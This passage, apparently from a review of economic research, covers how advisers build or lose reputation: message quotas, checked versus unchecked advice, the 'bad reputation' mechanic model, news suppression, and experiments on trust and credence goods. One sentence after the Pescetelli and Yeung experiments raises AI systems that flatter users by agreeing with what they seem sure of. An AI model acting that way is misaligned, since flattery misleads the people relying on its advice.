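A lying cost can also support rules other than honesty. Luo and Wolitzky apply their result to a well-known example in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. If receivers think the prosecutor might be committed to the rule that suits prosecutors best, a patient prosecutor who slightly dislikes accusing the innocent can secure the payoff from that rule, even though it recommends convicting some innocent people.

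### Quotas on messages

A receiver can also limit how often each message counts. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies such quotas when the receiver never sees the state and the adviser never sees what the receiver does. In one example, adapted from *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020), a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one of them is good, with equal odds, and only the think tank knows which. The lawmaker gets 4 from passing the good reform, 0 from passing the bad one and 3 from passing neither, so the lawmaker passes a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Whichever reform is good, the think tank gets 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither passes.

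In a single round, the think tank's average payoff can be no more than 1. If recommending reform 2 were as effective as recommending reform 1, it would always recommend reform 2, and the lawmaker would stop listening. To be believed, it has to make its recommendation of reform 2 less persuasive, which it can do by recommending reform 2 often enough that the lawmaker is only 75% sure of it and passes it half the time. Both recommendations are then worth 1 to the think tank. Lipnowski and Ravid's main observation is that senders of this kind gain credibility by degrading the information that serves them.

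A think tank that could bind itself to a rule would do better. Complete honesty would earn it 1.5 per round. Its best rule is to recommend reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also in a third of the cases where reform 1 is good, which earns it 5/3. The lawmaker averages 4 under honesty and 3.33 under that rule, compared with 3 from ignoring all advice.

Jain shows that repetition with quotas can replace a binding promise. Suppose the lawmaker divides time into blocks of 300 rounds and allows 100 recommendations of reform 1 and 200 of reform 2 in each block, matching the shares that the think tank's best rule would produce. The lawmaker follows each recommendation until that reform's quota runs out, then treats any further recommendation of it as a recommendation of the other reform. Reform 2 will pass 200 times in the block whatever the think tank says, so a patient think tank has almost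 nothing to gain by departing from the rule.

The quotas rarely interfere with advice that follows the rule. By chance, the think tank will recommend one of the reforms slightly too often, so the lawmaker must override about 6.5 recommendations per block on average, or 2%. In blocks of 30,000 rounds, the share falls to 0.2%.

Who gains depends on who sets the quotas. A lawmaker would prefer 150 of each, the same split that an honest think tank would send. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies receivers who can commit to a decision rule in advance, and finds that a fixed quota is still the best rule for the receiver even if the sender can first report its preferences and what information it could gather.

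### Tests that look for patterns

Jain proves that when states are independent from round to round, a receiver who looks for patterns in the messages learns no more than one who only counts them. In the running example, an honest adviser's messages look like a series of fair coin tosses. If a dishonest adviser ignores the signals and tosses a coin, every possible sequence of messages is exactly as likely as it would be under honesty. The same is true of any other way of assigning messages to signals that keeps the message frequencies unchanged, so no statistical test can detect it.

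Patterns in the messages can help a client judge an adviser if the state tends to persist. Suppose, in the running example, each month's state matches the previous month's 90% of the time. An honest adviser then repeats the previous month's message 76% of the time, while an adviser who reverses a random fifth of signals repeats it only 59% of the time. A client who compared messages in separate pairs of consecutive months would need about 71 pairs to lower the second adviser's reputation from 50% to 1%.

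In one of Jain's examples, the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability two thirds. The sender reports the truth in every odd round and repeats that message in the following round. If the sender ever fails to repeat a message, the receiver ignores all later ones. The receiver gets 7/3 per round this way, compared with at most 2 under any arrangement that relies only on message frequencies.

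But a careful liar can imitate patterns too. For the type of changing state that Jain studies, the adviser can invent a series of states that behaves statistically like the real one and report honestly on that, so the messages have the expected streaks. An adviser who reversed every signal in the example above would also pass, because flipping every message leaves the number of repeats unchanged. Pattern tests therefore catch only advisers who lie carelessly, or for whom imitating the pattern would defeat the purpose of lying.

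### Will the receiver enforce the quota?

Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion about almost the same situation, in which the quality of the advice and the receiver's response both stay private. They find that an ongoing relationship often helps, but that without feedback it can never give an expert the full benefit of a binding promise. Jain reports that, in their model, repetition doesn't raise the payoff at all for a sender who wants the same thing in every state. The think tank is such a sender, so its payoff stays at 1.

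The two models differ mainly in what they require of an equilibrium. Kuvalekar and colleagues use *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each player must do what is best for them at every point, given what they then believe. The think tank can't see what the lawmaker does, so the lawmaker's choice today doesn't affect later advice. The lawmaker therefore always does what seems best for the current round.

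A short argument shows why this holds the think tank to 1. Let $v$ be the most it can earn in any such equilibrium when states are independent. Reform 2 is 50% likely to be good before the think tank speaks, so at least one message must leave the lawmaker no more than 50% confident in it. After that message the lawmaker passes reform 1 or nothing, which gives the think tank at most 1 today and at most $v$ from then on. The think tank must be willing to send the message, so

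$$v\le(1-\delta)\times1+\delta v$$

and $v$ cannot be more than 1.

Quotas avoid this limit because the lawmaker sometimes acts against their own judgement. Suppose the think tank has used up its quota for reform 1 by recommending it more often than planned. The lawmaker then passes reform 2 for the rest of the block, even when the think tank recommends reform 1 and the lawmaker believes the recommendation. This rewards the think tank for its earlier restraint. If the lawmaker always followed their own judgement, they would never do this, and the quota would have no force.

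Jain allows it by using *uniform equilibrium*, in which each player has a single plan and, once players are patient enough, nobody can gain more than some tiny amount by departing from it. With blocks of 300 rounds, the lawmaker loses about 0.065 per round by enforcing the quotas, and the loss shrinks as the blocks get longer. In a uniform equilibrium, players can overlook a loss that small.

Tiny gains may matter more on the think tank's side. Margaria and Smolin (2018) point out in *Dynamic Communication with Biased Senders* that if a sender wants the same thing in every state and is tested on message frequencies, it would use up the favourable messages early. With $\delta=0.9999$, recommending reform 2 in the first 200 rounds of each block and reform 1 in the last 100 would raise the think tank's payoff by only about 0.003 per round. But the advice would then contain no information, and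 a lawmaker who kept following it would average 2, compared with 3 from ignoring it. The think tank has almost no reason to be truthful, so even slight impatience could ruin the arrangement.

Jain's answer therefore suits senders who don't mind waiting and receivers who can commit to a rule, such as an agency with a fixed number of approvals to give. A client who decides each month whether to believe a broker is closer to the receiver that Kuvalekar and colleagues describe.

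The receiver can do better if the adviser sees what the receiver does. In Margaria and Smolin's model, nobody verifies the messages, but the receiver's actions are public and the adviser cares only about those actions, so the receiver can keep a tally of how much the adviser has gained. The receiver usually follows the advice, but when the tally drifts too far from a target, the receiver ignores all messages for a while and chooses actions that bring it back. The adviser ends up with the same total whatever they say, so they lose nothing by telling the truth. The receiver has a reason to stick to the plan because the adviser would notice any departure and stop giving useful advice. If the players are patient, the receiver can make perfectly informed decisions in nearly every round, even in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

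Jain's model and that of Kuvalekar and colleagues are about incentives and have no hidden types. The receiver knows from the start that the adviser is strategic, so there is nothing to learn about the adviser's honesty. Quotas can give a strategic adviser a reason to be informative, but they can't help a receiver find out whether an adviser is honest.

### From checked questions to unchecked ones

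Many advisers give some advice that the client can check and some that nobody ever checks. A client will soon know whether a financial adviser's forecast for next month was right, but may never learn whether a different mortgage would have suited them better. The client may naturally judge the unchecked advice by the adviser's record on the rest.

Suppose the adviser in the running example can tell in advance which questions the client will check. A strategic adviser then reports the signal truthfully on those and lies only on the others. Both types are right 90% of the time on the checked questions, so for a perfect record on ten of them the likelihood ratio is

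$$\frac{P(\text{10 right out of 10}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{10 right out of 10}\mid\text{strategic})}=\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10}}=1$$

The client's opinion of the adviser should not change, however many correct answers the adviser gives. If the strategic adviser reverses every signal on the unchecked questions and the client starts at even odds that the adviser is strategic, the next unchecked answer is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, no better than a coin toss.

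The record becomes informative if an adviser's chance of lying is the same whether or not the client will check. This holds if the adviser cannot tell, when answering, which questions will be checked, as with unpredictable audits. A strategic adviser who reverses a fifth of all signals then gets ten out of ten checked questions right with probability $0.74^{10}$, or about 5%, compared with 35% for an honest adviser. Ten correct answers therefore give a likelihood ratio of 7.1 and raise the adviser's reputation from 50% to 88%.

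Clients are often unsure what the adviser can tell. Let $h$ be the client's probability that a strategic adviser can recognise the questions that will face a check. However long the record gets, a strategic adviser has at least $h$ times the honest adviser's chance of producing it, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed $1/h$:

| Chance that a strategic adviser can tell | Reputation after 10 right out of 10 | Highest possible reputation |
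|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

A client who thinks there is an even chance that the adviser can tell which answers will be checked should never become more than 67% confident that the adviser is honest, even after thousands of correct answers. To get past that limit, the client needs to find out how predictable the checks are.

An adviser's record on questions that clients can check is a good guide to the adviser's other advice only if the adviser is similarly accurate, as well as similarly honest, on both. The questions that clients can check tend to have quick and clear answers, and they may also be easier. Suppose an honest adviser's signal is right 90% of the time on next month's returns but only 60% of the time on returns over thirty years. Even a client who is certain of the adviser's honesty should then expect the long-range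 advice to be right only 60% of the time.

Checked questions can still help a receiver judge advice on unchecked ones, because they supply the missing base rate. If the questions are otherwise alike, an honest adviser should say "invest" about equally often on both. An adviser who lies only on unchecked questions, and only in favour of investing, might say it on 50% of checked questions and 70% of unchecked ones. With a hundred questions of each kind, fewer than one honest adviser in 300 would show a gap that large in that direction by chance. The comparison would miss an adviser who lies equally often in both directions, because those lies leave no gap.

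## When the advice decides whether it is checked

A client who turns down a private investment may never hear how it did. Suppose the client in the running example learns the state only if they invest. A strategic adviser who turns 40% of "invest" signals into "don't" is then right on 90% of the investments the client makes, the same as an honest adviser. The only sign the client could notice is that "invest" comes up 30% of the time instead of 50%. An adviser who turned 40% of "don't" signals into "invest" would be much easier to catch, because only 67% of the recommended investments would pay.

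Following advice can also keep the receiver from learning whether it was right. Someone who hires guards after a burglary warning and then has no burglary can't tell whether there would have been one without the guards. What would have happened if the receiver had acted differently is called the *counterfactual*. An adviser who can predict which advice will leave evidence may let that influence what they recommend, even if they don't want to mislead anyone.

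### A good mechanic without customers

In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), the best-known model of this kind, the adviser wants exactly what the receiver wants, but her concern for her reputation still ruins her business. She is a car mechanic who serves a new customer each round. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal odds, and only the mechanic finds out which. Later customers see which repair she made but not which one the car needed. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and not hiring her gives both sides 0. A customer who thinks the mechanic's choice of repair won't depend on the fault expects to lose 0.5 and stays away.

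Customers think there is a small chance that the mechanic is bad, meaning she replaces every engine. Otherwise she is good, and her payoff in each round is the same as the customer's. A good mechanic is still strategic, because she would make a wrong repair today if it helped her enough later.

The difficulty would not arise with only one customer. A good mechanic would make the right repair, and the customer would hire the mechanic unless the chance that she was bad exceeded two thirds.

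Suppose the game repeats, and the mechanic starts with a 1% chance of being bad. If a good mechanic always makes the right repair, she replaces half of all engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A single tune-up proves she is good. Seven replacements in a row raise the chance that she is bad to 56%, and an eighth raises it to 72%, at which point customers stop coming.

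A good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row finds that the eighth car needs a new engine too. Replacing it gives her a payoff of 1 today and nothing afterwards. A useless tune-up gives her −2 today, but it proves that she is good and gives her 1 in every later round. She prefers the tune-up if her discount factor is above 0.75.

The eighth customer can work this out. Whatever was wrong with the car, a good mechanic would do a tune-up and a bad one would replace the engine. The customer expects to lose 0.5 either way, so nobody hires a mechanic whose first seven repairs were engine replacements. But then a seventh replacement would end her business, so a good mechanic faces the same choice one car earlier. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Reputation in Markets* that the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. As a result, nobody ever hires her, even though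 customers are 99% sure that she is good. A mechanic who always made the right repair would have only a 1 in 128 chance of starting with seven engine replacements.

Once customers stay away, there are no repairs to learn from, so the mechanic's reputation stays at 99% forever, but it's worth nothing to her. In Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem, by contrast, a strategic adviser loses a reputation because new evidence keeps arriving. Fudenberg and Levine's bound can't help the mechanic, because without any business she has no record to contradict customers' doubts.

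The unravelling depends on the assumption that customers always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without it, she gets some work in some equilibria, but Ely and Välimäki show that her payoff still falls towards zero as she becomes more patient. If a tune-up brought many customers back, a patient mechanic would do one whether the car needed it or not. So in equilibrium a tune-up can't bring back many customers, even when it proves that she is good.

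Ely and Välimäki also found that a market can avoid these losses if customers have long-run objectives too. This is probably because a returning customer can use what a doubtful repair reveals about the mechanic, while a one-time customer bears the cost of the repair and only others can use the information.

An expert who deserves their bad reputation can get stuck in a similar way. Levine (2021) describes a trap in which few people deal with a partner who has a bad reputation, so hardly anyone would notice if the partner improved, and improving isn't worth the effort.

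### Which experts have this problem

*When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies the features of the mechanic's situation that cause the damage. Customers must be able to leave, and once they do, no new evidence about the expert can appear. Good conduct must sometimes produce results that look bad, as when a car really needs a new engine. The expert must also be able to avoid those results by treating customers worse. Finally, losing all customers must be the worst thing that can happen to the expert. If customers could do something worse, the threat might stop her from making useless tune-ups.

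These conditions also fit some situations very different from a garage. In one example, a teacher can teach well or badly, and can either run student evaluations honestly or rig them so that they are always good. If students suspect that the teacher might be the kind who teaches badly and rigs evaluations, a long run of good ones begins to look suspicious. An honest teacher is then tempted to teach badly now and then to get some poor evaluations. Students foresee this and don't take the class.

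The problem disappears if later customers see exactly what the expert did, because good conduct then never looks bad. Slightly imperfect news doesn't solve it. Suppose later customers also hear, with 99% accuracy, whether each repair fixed the car. A bad mechanic produces "new engine, car works" 50% of the time, and a mechanic who always makes the right repair produces it 49.5% of the time. Every engine replacement therefore counts against a mechanic, even when the news about it is good. Ely and colleagues prove that the result holds however accurate the news is, as long as it isn't perfect, although their proof requires the mechanic to be more patient as the news becomes more accurate.

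Payments to customers can solve the problem if customers can see them. If the mechanic gives a customer more than 0.5 along with the repair, hiring her is worthwhile even if the repair has nothing to do with the fault. A good mechanic can then pay to prove that she isn't the bad type, and customers hire her from then on. A smaller gift changes nothing, because customers still wouldn't come.

Customers will also come if they think there is a large enough chance that the mechanic is the honest type, who always makes the right repair regardless of what it does to her reputation. In Fudenberg and Levine's setting, a tiny chance was enough. Here, if the chance is above one third, customers hire her whatever a good mechanic would do, and there is an equilibrium in which a patient good mechanic earns almost 1 per round.

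A small chance doesn't help, even if the honest type is much more likely than the bad one. With the payoffs used here, the condition in Ely and colleagues' theorem implies that the patient mechanic's payoff still falls to zero whenever

$$P(\text{honest})\le\frac16\,P(\text{bad})^{0.72}$$

If the chance of a bad mechanic is one in a million, customers still stay away when the honest type is almost eight times as likely as the bad type. If the chance is one in a billion, the honest type can be about 54 times as likely and customers still stay away. The chance to pass for the honest type doesn't remove a good mechanic's reason to do a useless tune-up after a long run of engine replacements. That run also makes customers think the bad type has become more likely compared with the honest type.

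### Warnings that nobody tests

The mechanic loses the chance to be judged because her customers leave. An adviser can also lose that chance because the receiver trusts her advice and acts on it thoroughly. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) studies a technical adviser who warns successive workers that a project may be difficult. Her reputation here is for ability, which nobody knows, including her. High-ability advisers give correct warnings 75% of the time, and low-ability ones 60%.

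The worker can carry out the project in the standard way, which is cheaper and fails exactly when the warning was right, so a failure improves the adviser's reputation. Lashkery and Lukyanov call this the strong test. The worker can also use an intensive method, which costs more and succeeds whether or not the warning was right. The only check is then the weak test, an occasional outside assessment, which follows one intensive project in a hundred in their numerical example. In that example, when the adviser has low ability, a standard project is about 67 times as informative as an intensive one by the Kullback-Leibler measure.

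Workers who trust the warning pay for the intensive method. In the example, every worker uses it if the chance that the adviser has high ability is at least 40%, and no worker does if the chance is below one third. An adviser with a good enough reputation therefore goes almost unchecked.

Between those two levels, the choice depends on experience. A worker can easily learn the standard method by watching the previous worker use it, but reconstructing it without having watched takes more effort. An experienced worker values the standard method at about 0.246, an inexperienced one values it at 0.236, and both value the intensive method at 0.24. Experienced workers therefore choose the standard method, which tests the adviser's warnings, while inexperienced workers choose the intensive method and leave the warnings untested.

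This gives the adviser a reason to pause her advice. Suppose she starts with a reputation of 31% and an experienced worker. She releases a project with a warning, the worker uses the standard method, and the project fails. Her warning was right, so her reputation rises to 36%. The next worker has learned the standard method by watching and would use it too. The adviser withholds the next project, so the worker after that has nobody to watch and doesn't learn the standard method. When she resumes her advice, her reputation is still 36%, but the new worker chooses the intensive method.

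She wants to avoid the strong test because her payoff rises less steeply at higher reputations, so a fall in reputation hurts more than an equal rise helps. A test leaves her reputation the same on average but adds risk. But this aversion alone doesn't explain the interruption, because releasing the project would gain her 0.17 in the current round even after subtracting the loss from that risk. Lashkery and Lukyanov show that if the next worker kept the method despite a postponement, she would release the project at once. She gives up the gain to change how later workers carry out her projects.

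Her protection eventually ends because the outside assessments continue. In the example, a low-ability adviser loses it once unfavourable findings outnumber favourable ones by one. Findings go against her 60% of the time, so this takes five findings on average. Since findings come once in a hundred projects, the average wait is 500 projects. The model shows that an adviser can have this incentive, but it doesn't measure how often real advisers act on it. It also assumes that the adviser controls whether the project goes ahead, so it doesn't cover a worker who could do the same job without her.

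### Why trust can also expose an adviser

In the companion paper *Endogenous Vindication*, trust has the opposite effect on the evidence. An expert approves a project, and a client then decides how hard to work on it. The project succeeds only if it was sound and the client's effort pays off. A failure can therefore be explained by an unsound project or by too little effort, and the second explanation becomes less plausible the harder the client works.

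Suppose a high-ability expert's approved projects are sound 90% of the time, a low-ability expert's are sound 60% of the time, and the expert's reputation for high ability is 50%. If the client's effort makes a sound project succeed 30% of the time, a failure lowers that reputation only to 47%. If it makes a sound project succeed 90% of the time, a failure lowers it to 29%. A success raises the reputation to 60% in both cases. Clients work harder on a project when they trust the expert who approved it, so a failure reveals more about the ability of a trusted expert.

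The extra work has opposite effects in the two models on how much the receiver can learn from the outcome. Intensive implementation makes the project succeed whether or not the warning was right, so the receiver can't tell from a success whether it was. In the companion model, effort helps only if the expert was right to approve the project, so greater effort widens the gap in success rates between good and bad approvals from 30 percentage points to 90. Hiring guards after a burglary warning is an example of the first case, and keeping strictly to a coach's training plan is more like the second.

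The client may not learn more when outcomes become more revealing, because the expert may stop giving advice. The expert in *Endogenous Vindication* also earns a wage that depends on reputation and dislikes risk to it. If effort becomes easier, the client works harder and each failure does more harm to the expert's reputation. For some parameter values, the expert then permanently withholds approval, and the client is worse off than before. A cut in the fixed cost of starting a project can't have this effect, because it doesn't change how hard the client works.

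### Silence and scandal

Experts with better reputations may have more reason to avoid advice that will face a check. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a client always follows safe advice but is more likely to follow risky advice if the expert has a good reputation. The outcome affects the expert's reputation only when the client goes ahead. Under a condition on how revealing the outcomes are, experts with better reputations want stronger evidence before they recommend the risky option.

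News organisations face a similar choice when they hear about a possible scandal. In January 1998, *Newsweek*'s editor, Mark Whitaker, decided not to run a story about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky that a reporter had pursued for nearly a year. Whitaker later said that an error could have been "a mortal blow to Newsweek's reputation". The Drudge Report, a much less influential website, published the story instead.

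*Reputation and news suppression in the media industry* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2018) explains such decisions with a model in which readers may learn whether a published story was right, because other people investigate or a case goes to court. If no outlet publishes the story, readers never find out whether there was a scandal.

Take a newspaper with no rivals, and suppose a scandal is as likely as not. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a high-quality paper knows the truth and an ordinary one wants to pass for high-quality. The ordinary paper's source is right 70% of the time. If the paper's payoff is proportional to its reputation, it suppresses the following shares of the scandals its source reports:

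| Starting reputation | Truth never comes out | Truth comes out after half of scandal stories | Truth always comes out after a scandal story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| 80% | 0% | 36% | 86% |

When the truth always comes out after a scandal story, the share for a starting reputation $\pi$ and a source with accuracy $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}$$

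up to a maximum of 1. A false story would show that the paper is ordinary, which costs more when readers think highly of it. The paper with a reputation of 50% doesn't suppress everything, because a scandal story would then be a sign of high quality.

Here a higher chance of verification makes the paper stay silent more often, while in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model it made newspapers lean less towards their readers' beliefs. The results differ because Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers are equally likely to learn the truth whatever the paper prints, so a paper can't avoid exposure by choosing the safer report. If the truth about possible scandals came out just as often when the paper kept quiet, the ordinary paper in the table would publish every scandal its source reported, because the source is right 70% of the time and silence would look wrong more often than publication.

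Checks improve reporting when they cover what an adviser leaves out as well as what the adviser says. Checking only bold claims makes them riskier for the adviser, and checking them more often increases that risk.

In Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez's model, competition makes news outlets less likely to suppress scoops. If two outlets may have the same scoop, neither can count on silence to hide the truth, because the other's story may reveal it. Both then publish scoops from sources that are accurate enough, but still suppress those from weaker sources. If readers are already almost sure that there is a scandal, an ordinary outlet may instead make one up to match their belief.

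Readers lose from silence if a false accusation does as much harm as a missed scandal. But if a false accusation does more harm, the caution of a highly regarded newspaper can leave them better off.

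## Experiments on trust with and without feedback

Unlike the receivers in these models, real people rarely know how often each type of adviser would be right. If they never learn the truth, they can only compare advice with what they already think. Laboratory experiments have measured how well people judge advisers in this way, and how people give advice when receivers can catch some lies but not others.

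### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) reports three experiments in which people saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which held more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71% of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could then revise their answer. About half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, so they could work out whether the adviser had been right. The others got no feedback on individual trials. Pescetelli and Yeung measured trust by asking participants to rate each adviser, and measured influence by how far participants changed their confidence after hearing the advice.

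The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisers, who were right either 80% or 60% of the time and whose errors were independent of the participants' own. Two advisers were always right when they said they were sure, while the other two were no more accurate when sure than at other times. Even without feedback, participants were more influenced by accurate advisers and by those who were more accurate when confident. The no-feedback group's trust ratings showed the same pattern, but it fell just short of statistical significance. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of feedback.

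Participants without feedback could still notice how often an adviser agreed with them. If a participant is right with probability $a$, an adviser is right with probability $b$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the better advisers, who are right 80% of the time, on 62% of trials, and with the worse ones, who are right 60% of the time, on 54%. Agreement is therefore a sensible but noisy proxy for accuracy. Suppose a participant starts with even odds on which kind of adviser they have, and it is one of the worse ones. They would need about 44 trials on average to become 99% sure of this with feedback, and about 350 with agreement alone. Participants heard each adviser only 100 times.

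Participants can learn faster if they know when to trust their own answers. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on half the trials, guess on the rest and can tell which is which. They learn nothing from agreement with a guess, but on the other trials the two agreement rates are 74% and 58%, and the number of trials needed falls to about 150. Pescetelli and Yeung think people do something like this. Across the three experiments, a model that weights agreement by confidence fitted the revised answers of participants without feedback slightly better than one that only counts agreement.

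### When adviser and receiver make the same mistakes

The formula fails when two people's errors are related, for example because they follow the same news. In the second experiment, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung made the advice depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. The four advisers covered every combination of 80% or 60% accuracy and 80% or 60% agreement with the participant.

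One adviser was accurate but often disagreed with participants, and another was inaccurate but usually agreed. In ten typical trials, a participant gave seven right answers and three wrong ones. Each adviser agreed with about 5.5 of the right answers, but the accurate adviser agreed with an average of only 0.5 of the wrong ones, compared with 2.5 for the inaccurate adviser. Agreement from the accurate adviser should therefore have raised a participant's confidence from 70% to 92%, while agreement from the inaccurate one should have lowered it slightly, to 69%.

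Participants with feedback gave higher trust ratings to accurate advisers and, to a lesser extent, to those who agreed with them. Participants without feedback gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy made no detectable difference. Accurate advisers still had slightly more influence on these participants' answers, perhaps because people tend to feel less sure when they are wrong and so give less weight to agreement on those trials.

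In the third experiment, the researchers tested 50 people and excluded two. The three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time. When participants were right, the like-minded adviser agreed with 80% of their confident answers and 60% of their unsure ones. The reassuring adviser agreed with 60% of the confident answers and 80% of the unsure ones, and the neutral adviser agreed with 70% of both. The reassuring adviser was slightly more useful than the other two, because support helps people most when they are right but unsure.

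With feedback, participants trusted the reassuring adviser most and the like-minded one least. Without feedback, the like-minded adviser got the highest ratings and had the most influence, but this lead was statistically clear only over the neutral adviser. The reassuring adviser came second, although a receiver who weighted agreement by confidence should have trusted that adviser least.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of agents who began with different beliefs about which answer was more common. Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their initial belief, unless their perception was so noisy that they could hardly judge anyone. Frequent feedback or clear evidence reduced this tendency.

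These experiments test how a receiver learns about an adviser over about a hundred trials. They can't show whether a strategic adviser's reputation would last, because the advisers were recordings and could not exploit the receiver's trust. A strategic adviser might agree with whatever the receiver seemed sure of, and the same worry applies to AI systems that flatter their users.

### Lies that can and cannot come to light

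In their twenty-round game of friends and enemies, Ettinger and Jehiel had people play the enemies and computer programs play the friends. In several versions, about 25% of the time, enemies told the truth until the big fifth round and then lied. In the equilibrium of the version described earlier, they would do so only 14% of the time.

This tactic earned more than the other strategies that Ettinger and Jehiel observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie weren't cautious in the big round, even though a clean record by then would justify a reputation of only 65% in equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results if three quarters of participants reason coarsely, which roughly means that they consider how often each type lies overall but not when. So even perfect feedback may not protect a receiver who doesn't consider what a dishonest adviser would have done so far. The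 game can't test Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's theorem because its checks are exact and its last round is known.

Tergiman and Villeval (2019), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, studied a repeated game in which only some lies can be detected. The 579 participants included project managers, who each saw three cards, and investors, who did not. Each card had an even chance of showing a star. The manager reported a number of stars to the investor, who then decided whether to invest. Both then saw one randomly drawn card from the three, and the investment succeeded if it had a star.

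A manager who announces three stars is certain to be caught if the hand has none, and has a two in three chance of being caught if it has one. But no single draw can expose a manager who announces two stars when there are fewer, because a hand that really has two stars also contains a blank card.

More than 92% of participants lied at least once. When managers met a new investor each round, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that could be exposed. When pairs stayed together, investors often refused to invest again with a manager they had caught lying. Managers then stopped telling the riskiest lies but told deniable ones about as often. Giving each investor two competing managers didn't reduce lying either, although investors in lasting groups earned more because they could switch managers.

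An investor who counted the announcements could still detect frequent deniable lies. A manager who announced two stars whenever there were two or fewer would announce two in seven rounds out of eight, compared with three out of eight for an honest manager. The messages alone would lower this manager's reputation from 50% to 1% in about six rounds. A manager who told such lies only occasionally would keep a good reputation much longer.

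Tergiman and Villeval reached the same conclusions in an extra treatment where players did not know when the game would end. That treatment is closer to the theorem's setting, but a laboratory session is too short to show whether a reputation built on occasional deniable lies would eventually disappear.

### Forecasters who want to look well informed

Advisers may also misreport because they want to seem competent. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this with 94 participants, who played reporters and evaluators. Each ball had a coloured shell, which the reporter saw, and a hidden core. Half the time the ball came from an urn where the shell always matched the core, and otherwise from one where the two colours were unrelated. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the shell had been informative. The higher this estimate,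 the more the reporter earned. Reporters could call an orange shell blue, but not a blue shell orange.

Blue cores were more common, making up 60% of the total in some blocks of rounds and 80% in others. Suppose the share is 60% and the evaluator believes every report. For a reporter who has seen an orange shell, the expected estimates are:

| What the evaluator sees | Reporter says "orange" | Reporter says "blue" |
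|---|---|---|
| Only the report | 44% | 55% |
| The report and the core | 44% | 22% |

When the evaluator can't see the core, a reporter does best by leaning towards the likelier colour, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers do. Letting the evaluator see the core removes this incentive, but not if 80% of cores are blue. A reporter who sees an orange shell then earns an expected 38% by falsely reporting "blue" and only 29% by honestly reporting "orange", because the shell is too weak a sign to make an orange core more likely than a blue one.

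Once reporters had experience with the game, they chose to report honestly 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but about half of the plans were dishonest even where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

Evaluators had trouble working out what reporters were doing. When 80% of cores were blue, their average estimate after a wrong "blue" report was 30%, but it should have been 44% given how often reporters lied. The average was also lower than the 35% when 60% of cores were blue, even though reporters lied more in the 80% case, which should have made a wrong "blue" less damaging. Another 47 people played as reporters against a computer that accepted every report. With 60% blue cores, honest plans rose to about 66%, so reporters were more honest when they could count on being believed.

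Meloso and colleagues always revealed the core, so they did not test the prediction in the first row of the table. They also matched reporters with evaluators at random in every round, which kept reporters from building a reputation with anyone. The experiment can therefore show why an adviser might distort one report, but not how trust changes over a long relationship.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

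A driver can tell whether a repaired car runs, but may never know whether it needed such an expensive repair. Economists call services like this *credence goods*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter studied them in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), an experiment with 936 students and 16 sets of market rules.

Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had a small or a large problem, with equal odds, and only the seller knew which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. A seller could undertreat a large problem, which the buyer would notice because it remained unsolved. But a buyer whose problem was solved couldn't tell whether a cheaper treatment would have been enough.

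Under *liability*, sellers had to solve the problem. Under *verifiability*, buyers saw which treatment they had received and paid the price for that treatment, but still did not learn whether they had needed it. Under *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but did not know how those sellers had treated others. Without competition between sellers, the results were:

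| Market rules | Share of possible trades made | Large problems undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Verifiability only | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| Liability only | 82% | 0% | 84% |

Reputation on its own significantly increased trade. It also reduced overcharging, where a seller provides the cheap treatment but charges for the expensive one, from 88% to 62% of the cases where this was possible. But undertreatment did not fall, and the increase in total gains was not statistically significant. Liability worked much better because it made undertreatment impossible, whatever buyers believed about the seller.

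In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. A seller who priced both treatments to earn the same profit would have no reason to choose the wrong one, and buyers could see this from the prices. In the experiment, sellers without competition or a reputation priced this way only about 4% of the time.

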